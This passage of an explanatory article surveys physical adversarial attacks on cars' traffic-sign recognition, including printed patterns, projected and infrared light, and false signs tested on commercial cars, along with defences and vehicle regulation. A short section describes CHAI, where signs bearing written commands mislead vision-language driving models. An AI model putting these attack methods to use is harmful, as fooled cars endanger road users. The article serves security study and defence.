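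### From a wrong label to a wrong action

The attack first has to get past the detector, either by making it miss the sign or by leaving the classifier with a misleading crop. Driving software then usually runs a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. A typical tracker accepts an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after several consecutive frames without it, so one misread frame makes no difference. Baidu's Apollo platform needs four frames to accept an object and six to drop it, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023).

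Some cars may also compare the camera's result with a map. Radar and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, can confirm that something solid stands beside the road, but they are little help in reading a sign. The planning software then decides whether to brake, and a correct label must reach it while the car still has room to stop.

Finally, the effect of a misread sign depends on whether the car has a driver. If the car only displays the signs it recognizes on its dashboard, an attentive driver still sees the real stop sign and can ignore the missing symbol. A driverless taxi has no driver to catch the error.

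### Printed attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years but did not reveal which car gave which result. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one that could read both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The team tried three printed hiding attacks. One was a version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues that works on detectors, and the others were two later methods called SIB and FTE. They computed each pattern on two publicly available detectors, which made 30 combinations in total.

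The researchers tested on sunny afternoons, in ambient light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux, and drove each combination three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car passes it. A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and the cars displayed it only as they passed. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

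Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect and two succeeded in all three runs, for a success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the three attacks transferred to other research models 51.6% of the time on average.

| Attack | Transfer in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack that had transferred best between research models failed on every car, even though its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car. The only two successes in the tests were on the stop sign and on the same car, which still read the speed-limit sign correctly under all six patterns.

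Three runs are too few to establish a success rate of 100%. An attack that works half the time would succeed three times in a row in one test out of eight. The failures are stronger evidence because they span 84 runs. The team had to rebuild all three attacks because the inventors had not released their code. On research models, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better.

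The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is optimistic because the figure counts all the sales of five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

The test used printed patterns, so it also provides little evidence about attacks that use projected light. At 25,000 lux, SLAP's projector would have added only about 3% to the light on the sign, so the attack would probably have failed regardless of the cars' software. At dusk, a projected pattern might do better or worse than the printed ones did.

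### Signs that a car remembers

While looking for an explanation, the team found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, and hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where it had been. In every run, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. A stop symbol stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared once the car had passed it.

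Wang, Xie and colleagues use the term "spatial memorization" for when the car stores a sign's type and position until it has driven past. An ordinary tracker discards an object within about three seconds.

Hiding a sign is much harder because the car stores it after one correct reading anywhere on the approach. The same design helps the attacker in an appearing attack, since the car only has to accept the false sign once.

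The team suggests that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks failed. It can't be the only reason, because the car without this memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the car that missed the stop sign had the memory. Poor transfer to an unfamiliar model is a simpler explanation for many of the failures. Maps are not the reason, because the team put its signs on the roof of a parking structure, where no map would list them.

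### How many chances does the car get?

The team built two measures of success on this finding. Suppose the car gets m separate chances to read the sign as it approaches. A hiding attack has success rates f₁ to f_m at those chances, and an appearing attack has success rates a₁ to a_m. The probability of fooling the car over the whole approach is then:

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − a_m)

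The number of chances is m = d / (v · t), where d is the distance from which the car can read the sign, v is its speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to store what it has read. The experiment showed that one second is enough, but the minimum may be shorter. If a car can read the sign from 30 metres and is travelling at 25 mph, there are fewer than three chances when t is one second. If a single frame were enough and the camera took 20 per second, there would be more than 50 chances.

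Wang, Xie and colleagues illustrate their measures with two to five chances. The table also includes figures for ten chances, assuming the same success rate at each one.

| Success rate at each chance | 2 chances | 5 chances | 10 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Hiding, 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| Hiding, 77% | 59% | 27% | 7% |
| Appearing, 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, a hiding attack needs to succeed 99% of the time at each one to fool the car in nine approaches out of ten. At 77%, roughly the lowest rate SLAP achieved on the road, it would hide the sign in only 7% of approaches. If the car accepts a false sign 10% of the time, it would do so at least once in 65% of approaches.

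By the same formula, driving at 5 mph also made the commercial test harder for the attacker. Over 30 metres, with t at one second, a car at that speed has about 13 chances to detect the sign. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would work in about 24% of approaches, compared with 75% at 25 mph.

Making a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, as OPAD tries to do, has to meet both conditions. The car must never read "stop", and it must read the chosen speed limit at least once. Let h be the probability that a given reading is anything other than "stop", and a the probability that it is the chosen limit. With ten chances, the probability of meeting both conditions is:

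h¹⁰ − (h − a)¹⁰

If h is 90% and a is 30%, this comes to 34%. In another 63% of approaches, the car would read both "stop" and the speed limit at some point. Raising a to 90% would only increase the 34% to 35%, so the hard part is preventing the car from reading "stop" even once.

How a car would handle two conflicting readings is unknown. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test attacks that change one sign into another, but they point out that the result depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away. OPAD's pattern stopped working when the camera zoomed far out, so such a car might well store "stop" before the attack took effect. If the car keeps the last reading, the attack has to keep working until the car is close to the sign.

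This arithmetic treats the chances as independent, which they are not. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and an attack that fails 8 metres from the sign on one drive will probably fail there on the next. If success depends mainly on something that stays the same for a whole approach, such as the weather, a hiding attack with a 77% success rate at each chance could work in as many as 77% of approaches. But if the attack fails at least once in every approach, it would never work. Likewise, the false sign with a 10% rate at each chance could appear in 10% to 100% of approaches.

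The team also applied its measures to frame-level results for the three printed attacks, this time on detectors the attacker knew. It averaged over three speeds and a range of values for t.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The stickers worked in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. This low rate at close range accounts for much of the drop. The success rate per frame of SIB's appearing version was only about a third of the hiding version's, but its estimated success rate per approach was 87.6%, almost twice the hiding version's.

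These measures also have a weakness for stop signs, because they count an attack as a failure if the car reads the sign correctly in the last few metres, when it may be too late to stop. This matters for attacks that work best from a distance, such as Kühr and colleagues' rotating display.

### Does the car stop?

Driving simulations can account for braking distance. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, included an early test of this kind. Two printed attacks never made the simulated car run a stop sign. A third did at 10 mph but not at 15 to 30 mph, probably because a slow car needs little room to stop, so an attack that works only near the sign is enough.

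Wang, Luo and colleagues then tested five combinations of a printed attack and a detector. They filmed the altered signs outdoors from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often the detector found them in each distance range, and randomly deleted detections in a simulator to match those rates. The simulated car also had a tracker, Apollo's planner and openpilot's speed control. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car stopped in every run, even though the best attack had succeeded in 71.2% of frames.

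The attacks worked mostly when the car was still too far away for a missed sign to matter. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in most frames beyond 20 metres, but the detector found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. This gave the tracker plenty of time to accept the sign before the car had to brake.

The team redesigned the attacks with this in mind. A sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so the camera on a car approaching at constant speed records the sign at around 30 pixels in four times as many frames as at around 60. Earlier searches had treated all sizes as equally common. The new version weighted each size by how often it occurs and ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. The table shows how often the simulated car then ran the stop sign. Each figure is based on ten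 runs.

| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLOv2 | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | not reported |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The attacks became more effective at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. These results show that a tracker alone does not protect a car against an attacker who knows its detector.

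The earlier rate of zero also depended on how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph with gentle braking (3.4 metres per second squared), the original version of FTE made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with another set. With hard braking, the car never ran the sign. The simulation also deletes detections independently of one another, which makes long stretches of missed frames rarer than they would be if errors came in clusters. This probably makes the car look safer than it is.

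At 35 mph, the simulated car needed about 20 metres to stop, even with hard braking. SLAP's road test began 18 metres from the sign, so it can't show whether projected light would make the car run the sign.

### False signs on production cars

Appearing attacks have done much better on commercial cars, as the memory effect predicts. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make printed pictures that a detector reads as road signs. The researchers drove two production cars past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each arrangement. One car displayed a limit of 5 km/h and the other a "children crossing" warning. The overall success rate was 97%.

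People would usually not mistake the pictures for real signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought DiffSign's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

In all ten runs of a simulator test, a DiffSign picture made a car stop for a stop sign that was not there. Three sets of pictures made with older methods never made it stop. The car recognised one of the older pictures only from about 15 metres, too late to affect its driving, but it recognised DiffSign's from 30 metres.

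Very short errors can also make a car brake. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used repeating patterns to confuse stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The attack did not involve signs, but a Tesla also stopped for a stop sign shown briefly in an advertisement. Together, these cases suggest that it is easier to make a car stop needlessly than to make it miss a stop.

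### Newer driving systems

Research on driving software has been moving towards vision-language models, which process images and text together and can explain a scene in words. Some of these systems turn camera images directly into driving decisions, so there may be no separate sign label for an attacker to change.

In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models on GTSRB photographs altered with Zhong and colleagues' shadow attack. Without extra training, the models read at most 31% of signs correctly. After training on road signs, they read 80% to 87% of the shadowed signs correctly, 9 to 16 percentage points below their results on clean ones. The accuracy of two ordinary image networks fell further, by 39 points to 56% for one and by 73 points to 23% for the other.

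This suggests that the newer models would be harder to fool with a shadow, although an attacker who designed shadows specifically for them might do better. These models used to be too slow for driving. One of the six took 851 milliseconds per picture on a powerful data-centre chip, but a newer one took 80.

A model's ability to read text also gives attackers a new way to mislead it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with plain written commands. In one test, the driving model DriveLM still waited for pedestrians when it was shown a sign with the word "Proceed", but it drove on when the same word was in different colours. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM and at least 87% of tests on a real robotic vehicle. A person can read such a sign too, so the attack is closer to a projected fake sign than to OPAD.

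It is still unclear how these systems respond to computed patterns on the road. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) studies patches in a driving simulator, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the systems' robustness to patches "a major concern". Neither tests light on a real sign. There appears to be no published test of a driverless taxi facing a sign altered with light.

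### How serious is the threat?

Researchers who consider the threat serious point to what a successful attack could do. A car that misses a stop sign can enter a junction in front of other traffic. One that misses a 25 mph limit may drive too fast past a school, and one that brakes for a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway may be hit from behind. Martinovic and co-authors also argue that an attacker with a projector could wait for a particular car and switch the light off afterwards.

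*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the sceptics' case. An attacker who wants to cause a crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down, all of which are easier than computing a pattern. A self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway, because signs blow over and some junctions lack one they should have.

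The first argument is convincing for an attacker who does not care which vehicles crash. It is weaker for one who wants to affect a single car without leaving evidence, because everyone can see a bag over a sign until somebody removes it. But the projector attacks need dim light and equipment within a few metres of the sign, and the attacker usually needs to know the car's model, so few people would have both the reason and the means to carry one out.

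The second argument is stronger for attacks that hide a sign than for attacks that produce a false one. A car that slows down at every unmarked junction is fairly safe if an attacker hides the stop sign. That caution would not help with a false speed limit, and could make the car more likely to brake for a false stop sign. An attacker can also choose the most dangerous junction, whereas natural failures happen at random places.

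A brief search of the news up to early December 2026 found no recorded case of anyone attacking a car on a public road by altering a sign, with light or otherwise. People who want to interfere with driverless taxis have used simpler methods. A man in Denver has been stopping Waymo's taxis by boxing them in with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). The cars treat the cones as the edge of a closed area. Police link the man to about 30 egg-throwing incidents since September (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*).

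Driverless taxis also make serious mistakes without an attacker. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of them after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

By December, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. No sign attacks were recorded over that distance, which suggests that they are rare but does not show that the cars would resist one. A projector attack leaves no trace, so investigators might also mistake a successful one for an ordinary software error.

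## What defends against misleading light?

A defence can protect the sign, the camera, the recognition model or the car's final decision. The clearest success so far is an infrared filter on the camera, which stopped one attack completely but has no effect on visible light. Against projected patterns, retraining the model has worked best, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could find new patterns that fool the retrained model.

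### Changing the light on the sign

Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest constantly lighting signs with a known pattern, or arranging the lighting so that a sign's key features are close to saturation. They tested neither idea.

Shining a constant light on a sign would reduce the contrast a projector can produce. In SLAP's dimmest test, a lamp that added 480 lux would have lowered the contrast from 7.7 to 2.3, the same as in the brightest test. In that brightest test, the attack rarely fooled YOLOv3 but still usually fooled LISA-CNN. Adding 480 lux to a 60 cm stop sign takes only about 140 lumens, less than a fifth of a typical household bulb's output. But every protected sign would need electricity and maintenance, and an attacker could respond with a stronger or closer projector.

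The strength of the constant light probably matters more than its pattern. An attacker who calibrates the projector at the sign would measure a fixed pattern as part of the ambient light and could compensate for it.

Car headlights are too weak to replace the lamp. The Bochum group calculated in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that regulations allow headlights to put at most about 22 lux on a sign two metres up and nine metres away. Headlights made no significant difference to the group's infrared attack.

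Saturation would protect a white letter because a projector can only add light, and the camera's reading is already at its maximum. However, saturation depends on the camera's exposure, which a road authority does not control, and overexposure makes signs harder to read even without an attack.

A road authority could defend against infrared light by covering signs with a film that absorbs it. The Bochum group tried several films on a 20 km/h sign and reports, without giving figures, that they made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

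### Filters and shutters

Kühr and colleagues photographed their rotating infrared display using the same type of image sensor with and without an infrared filter. The two classifiers misread the sign in every picture taken without the filter, but read every filtered picture correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%. A filter should also stop the infrared laser and lamp if it blocks their wavelengths. The laser's main wavelength, 780 nm, is close to visible light, so whether a filter blocks it depends on the filter's exact cutoff.

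The Bochum group considers filters infeasible because they would impair night vision and add to the cost of cars, which each have many cameras. The cost argument is not very convincing for new cars, since most ordinary cameras already include such a filter. Replacing the cameras in cars already on the road would be much harder. Impaired night vision is a more serious objection, but a car could keep an unfiltered camera for driving in the dark and use a filtered one to check signs.

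The group also mentions new sensors that imitate a filter's effect on colour but stay sensitive to infrared light at night. These sensors might not protect a car from the rotating display, which works only in dim light.

A different kind of camera could defend against flickering light. A global shutter exposes the whole picture at once, so a flickering lamp could not produce stripes, though it could still change the sign's colour from frame to frame. A rolling-shutter camera could instead expose its rows in random order, which would scatter each stripe across the picture. Neither design would help against a steady projection. Carmakers would also have to pay for different cameras, and the published GhostStripe experiments did not test either design.

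### Retraining the model

Adversarial training shows a network altered pictures with their correct labels while it is learning. Martinovic and co-authors tried this with the two sign classifiers that they had attacked with SLAP. They trained new versions to minimise this sum, averaged over the training pictures:

J(θ, x, y) + 0.2 · J(θ, x′, y)

Here x is an ordinary picture and x′ is the same picture after an FGSM step of size 0.2. The second term penalises the network for misreading the altered picture. This training reduced accuracy on unaltered signs only slightly, from 98.47% to 98.08% for GTSRB-CNN and from 95.90% to 95.55% for LISA-CNN.

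The team then ran the videos from the lecture theatre through the new networks. They also tested input randomization, which randomly resizes each frame and adds a border before the original network processes it. The table shows the share of frames in which each network failed to recognise the stop sign.

| Ambient light | GTSRB-CNN, no defence | GTSRB-CNN, adversarial training | GTSRB-CNN, randomization | LISA-CNN, no defence | LISA-CNN, adversarial training | LISA-CNN, randomization |
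|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.96% | 20.23% | 99.55% | 100.00% | 0.06% | 100.00% |
| 180 lux | 90.53% | 23.57% | 90.02% | 99.95% | 0.88% | 99.90% |
| 300 lux | 56.51% | 48.18% | 86.78% | 99.81% | 0.00% | 99.98% |
| 440 lux | 56.34% | 40.24% | 82.96% | 98.44% | 0.59% | 99.95% |
| 600 lux | 12.79% | 10.91% | 51.37% | 69.05% | 0.04% | 95.71% |

Adversarial training appears to protect LISA-CNN almost completely. However, the team computed the patterns for the old weights, which retraining changes, so some of the improvement in both networks may come from the retraining itself, not from the altered pictures.

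Retraining also made GTSRB-CNN less vulnerable to patterns computed for other models. At 600 lux, the pattern made for YOLOv3 caused the original network to miss the sign in 32.5% of frames and the retrained network in none. Patterns made for the original GTSRB-CNN still worked on the retrained network in 43.1% of frames at 300 lux.

A proper test of the defence would have required the team to compute new patterns for the retrained networks. They acknowledge that they let the defender adapt to the attack but did not let the attacker adapt in response.

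Input randomization failed against SLAP because the attack's search had already averaged over changes in size and position. It made results worse in brighter light, probably because the original networks were trained on too little variety and the random changes caused errors.

Adversarial training was less effective in the Bochum group's simulations of infrared light. It lowered the attack's success rate from 95.2% to 62.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean signs. Smoothing the picture, which replaces each pixel with a typical value from its surroundings, lowered the success rate to 61.8% or 67.7%, depending on the method, but reduced accuracy on clean signs by two to three percentage points.

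Both teams trained their networks on ordinary digital attacks, which do not look much like coloured light on a sign. A projector-camera model could generate more realistic training pictures, which might improve the defence against light, although the network could still be vulnerable to patterns it had not seen.

### Detecting an attack

SentiNet, a detector designed for stickers, looks for a small part of the picture that controls the classifier's answer. It cuts out the most influential region and pastes it onto other, harmless pictures. If the region changes the labels of many of those pictures, SentiNet treats it as a likely attack. It also replaces the region with random noise or a checkerboard to see whether simply covering that area would have the same effect.

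Martinovic and co-authors tested SentiNet on 100 attacked frames for each network and light level, and it missed between 93% and 100% of them. Projected light covers the whole sign, so the most influential region is roughly the sign itself. The same is true of an ordinary sign, which also changes the label when pasted over another picture, so SentiNet has little basis for telling an attacked sign from an ordinary one. It might do better against a laser spot, which covers only part of the sign.

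Other detectors look for traces of a particular light source, such as the grainy speckle left by an infrared laser. The Bochum group's lamp produces hardly any speckle, so a speckle detector would probably miss it.

The group instead designed a detector for its own attack, which covers a sign with small squares. The detector uses an image model called Segment Anything to divide the picture into separate shapes, and raises an alarm if there are too many. The table shows the results on real photographs and video frames.

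| Camera | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Threshold | Clean pictures accepted | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 400 | 22 shapes | 100% | 2.05% |
| Moving car | 476 | 1,158 | 9 shapes | 96.63% | 25.3% |

The detector missed more attacks from the moving car, probably because some signs were up to 30 metres away and too small to divide reliably. The group chose a different threshold for each setting from the same pictures it used to measure the results, so the detector could perform worse on new roads. With only 54 clean pictures in the stationary test, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 5%. An attacker could also try a pattern with fewer shapes. The detector would work poorly against the rotating display, which may add only a single disc.

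Kühr and colleagues built a detector for that display. On their camera, infrared light looks magenta, but the brightest part of the disc looks white because it saturates all three colours. Their program finds these white areas and examines the pixels in and around them. It raises an alarm if more of those pixels are near maximum in red and blue than in green.

In tests on more than 180,000 images, the defense raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images and caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the sign, the display and the lighting. The lowest rate was for a 20 cm display on a speed-limit sign. The method depends on how one sensor records infrared light, so a carmaker would have to adapt it to each type of camera.

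### Guarantees against patches

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, so defenders don't have to guess what the next attacker will try. PatchCleanser, which works with any image classifier, covers parts of the picture with opaque masks, positioned so that at least one will completely hide any patch up to a given size.

To certify a picture, PatchCleanser checks that the classifier gives the right label with every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch of the given size, one of the masks hides it, and adding any second mask leaves a picture that the classifier has already labeled correctly. PatchCleanser looks for this agreement across second masks when it chooses its answer, so the patch cannot change the label of a certified picture.

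Road signs are difficult for this method because a mask can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) addresses this by training classifiers on pictures with pairs of masks, placed more often near the centre of the sign. On GTSRB, the share of pictures with both a correct label and a guarantee rose from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%, depending on the classifier. Accuracy on pictures with computed patches rose from about 73–75% to 81–86%.

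This is a large improvement, but at least 40% of the pictures still have no guarantee. The proof does not cover light that changes the whole sign, because a mask large enough to hide all the changes would hide the sign too. The proof could cover a small laser spot if the light changes no pixels outside the assumed patch.

### Comparing defences on several attacks

A defence that helps against one attack can make another more effective. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compares ten defences on GTSRB and LISA, using four networks and simulated shadows, added light and stickers. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18 on GTSRB. The first row gives its accuracy without a defence, and the other rows give the change in percentage points with each defence.

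| Defence | Clean signs | Added light | Shadows | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 96.0% | 75.8% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 |
| Median filter | −4.8 | −7.5 | −12.8 | −5.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | −22.0 | −8.3 | −29.4 | +0.7 |
| Averaging over noisy copies | −3.7 | −6.8 | −11.7 | +0.4 |
| LAMDA | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |

JPEG compression removes fine detail, which helped against stickers but hurt against shadows. A shadow survives compression because it is large and smooth, while the sign loses some of the detail the network needs. Random resizing did badly even on clean signs, consistent with the SLAP result.

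LAMDA, the team's own method, was the only one that improved accuracy for every combination of attack, network and dataset. Before training, a vision-language model describes each type of sign in a sentence, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers. The network then learns by minimising a sum of three losses:

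L = L_label + λ L_description + μ L_name

The first loss term is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The second pulls the network's internal representation of a picture towards the description of the correct sign. The third teaches the network which signs have similar names. The best results came from setting both λ and μ to 1. The trained network does not need the text, so it runs as fast as before.

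The descriptions seem to matter. When the team replaced them with irrelevant text, accuracy on shadowed signs fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. This may be because the descriptions direct the network towards borders, shapes and symbols, which usually remain visible under a shadow.

Many attacks still succeeded. The largest accuracy gain against added light was 13.2 points, for ResNet-34 on LISA, but this brought it to only about 55%. The team also computed the attacks against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, not against the networks they were defending, and left out adversarial training. In their only physical test, which used stickers, correct readings rose from 6 to 12 out of 16.

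With LAMDA, all four networks reach about 99.99% accuracy on clean signs from GTSRB, or roughly one error in 10,000 pictures. That is surprisingly high for a dataset that includes blurred and overexposed signs, so another group should repeat the test.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports similarly mixed results for the printed DiffSign pictures. Most general defences stopped only some of the attacks, even at high strength, and reducing the number of brightness levels did not help. NAPGuard, a detector of suspicious patches, appeared to be the least effective defence of its kind, though the system still detected 97% of genuine signs with NAPGuard running.

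### Checks across the whole car

One defense is for the car to compare readings from successive frames and reject a label that keeps changing. The Bochum group argues that this would do little against its infrared attack. In one video of 163 frames, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in every frame but one, and that exception looks much like the occasional error that any classifier makes.

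That video was one of the attack's best results. When the group made a stop sign look like a speed limit at 30 km/h, the classifier did not give the chosen label in 15.5% of frames, which could have raised suspicion. The group did not test any published consistency checks, because their code was unavailable or did not suit the attack. If a car remembers signs, a single accepted "stop" reading would also defeat a hiding attack.

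Comparing the outputs of several classifiers could also help, because a pattern made for one classifier often fails on others, as Li and colleagues point out. But their CAPAA attack shows that an attacker can target several known classifiers at once, so the comparison is most useful if the attacker does not have copies of them. Running several classifiers also takes more computing time.

A second camera would be particularly useful against flickering light, because GhostStripe adjusts its signal to one camera's lens, exposure and timing. But the car has to compare the two cameras' readings. Baidu's Apollo, for instance, gives priority to its telephoto camera when reading traffic lights and uses the wide-angle one as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera. A second camera helps less against a steady projection, because both cameras record the same pattern.

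A map that lists road signs does not depend on light, so a car can stop at a mapped stop sign whatever its camera detects. But detailed maps are expensive to keep up to date, and they may lack temporary signs, new roads and remote areas. The car also needs a rule for when the map and camera disagree. The Bochum group expects a car to brake if it sees a 20 km/h sign where its map lists 80, so an attacker could still make it slow down for no reason. But a car that always followed the map would ignore real signs at roadworks.

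Lidar can check whether an apparent sign is a solid object of the right shape, which would expose a picture projected onto a wall or a tree. It would not expose OPAD or SLAP, because they project light onto a real metal sign. Context checks have a similar limit. They could flag a speed-limit sign in a lorry's advertisement because of its odd location, but a pattern projected onto a stop sign leaves the post, the junction and the octagonal outline unchanged. A car could use the outline as evidence, since a stop sign's octagon does not match a round speed-limit sign. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised SLAP's stop sign by its shape, but the outline would not help to distinguish one speed limit from another.

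### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It took effect in 2021, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. To get a type of car approved, the manufacturer must assess the risks of cyberattacks, protect the car against them and test the protection. It must also watch for new attacks after the car goes on sale. The regulation does not prescribe a test with altered road signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so whether it covers light shone on a metal sign is debatable.

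ISO 21448, a voluntary safety standard, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but cannot cope with the situation, for instance when glare hides a sign. It excludes cyberattacks, so a carmaker following it would have reason to test signs under natural shadows and low sun, but not under a pattern someone had computed to fool the classifier.
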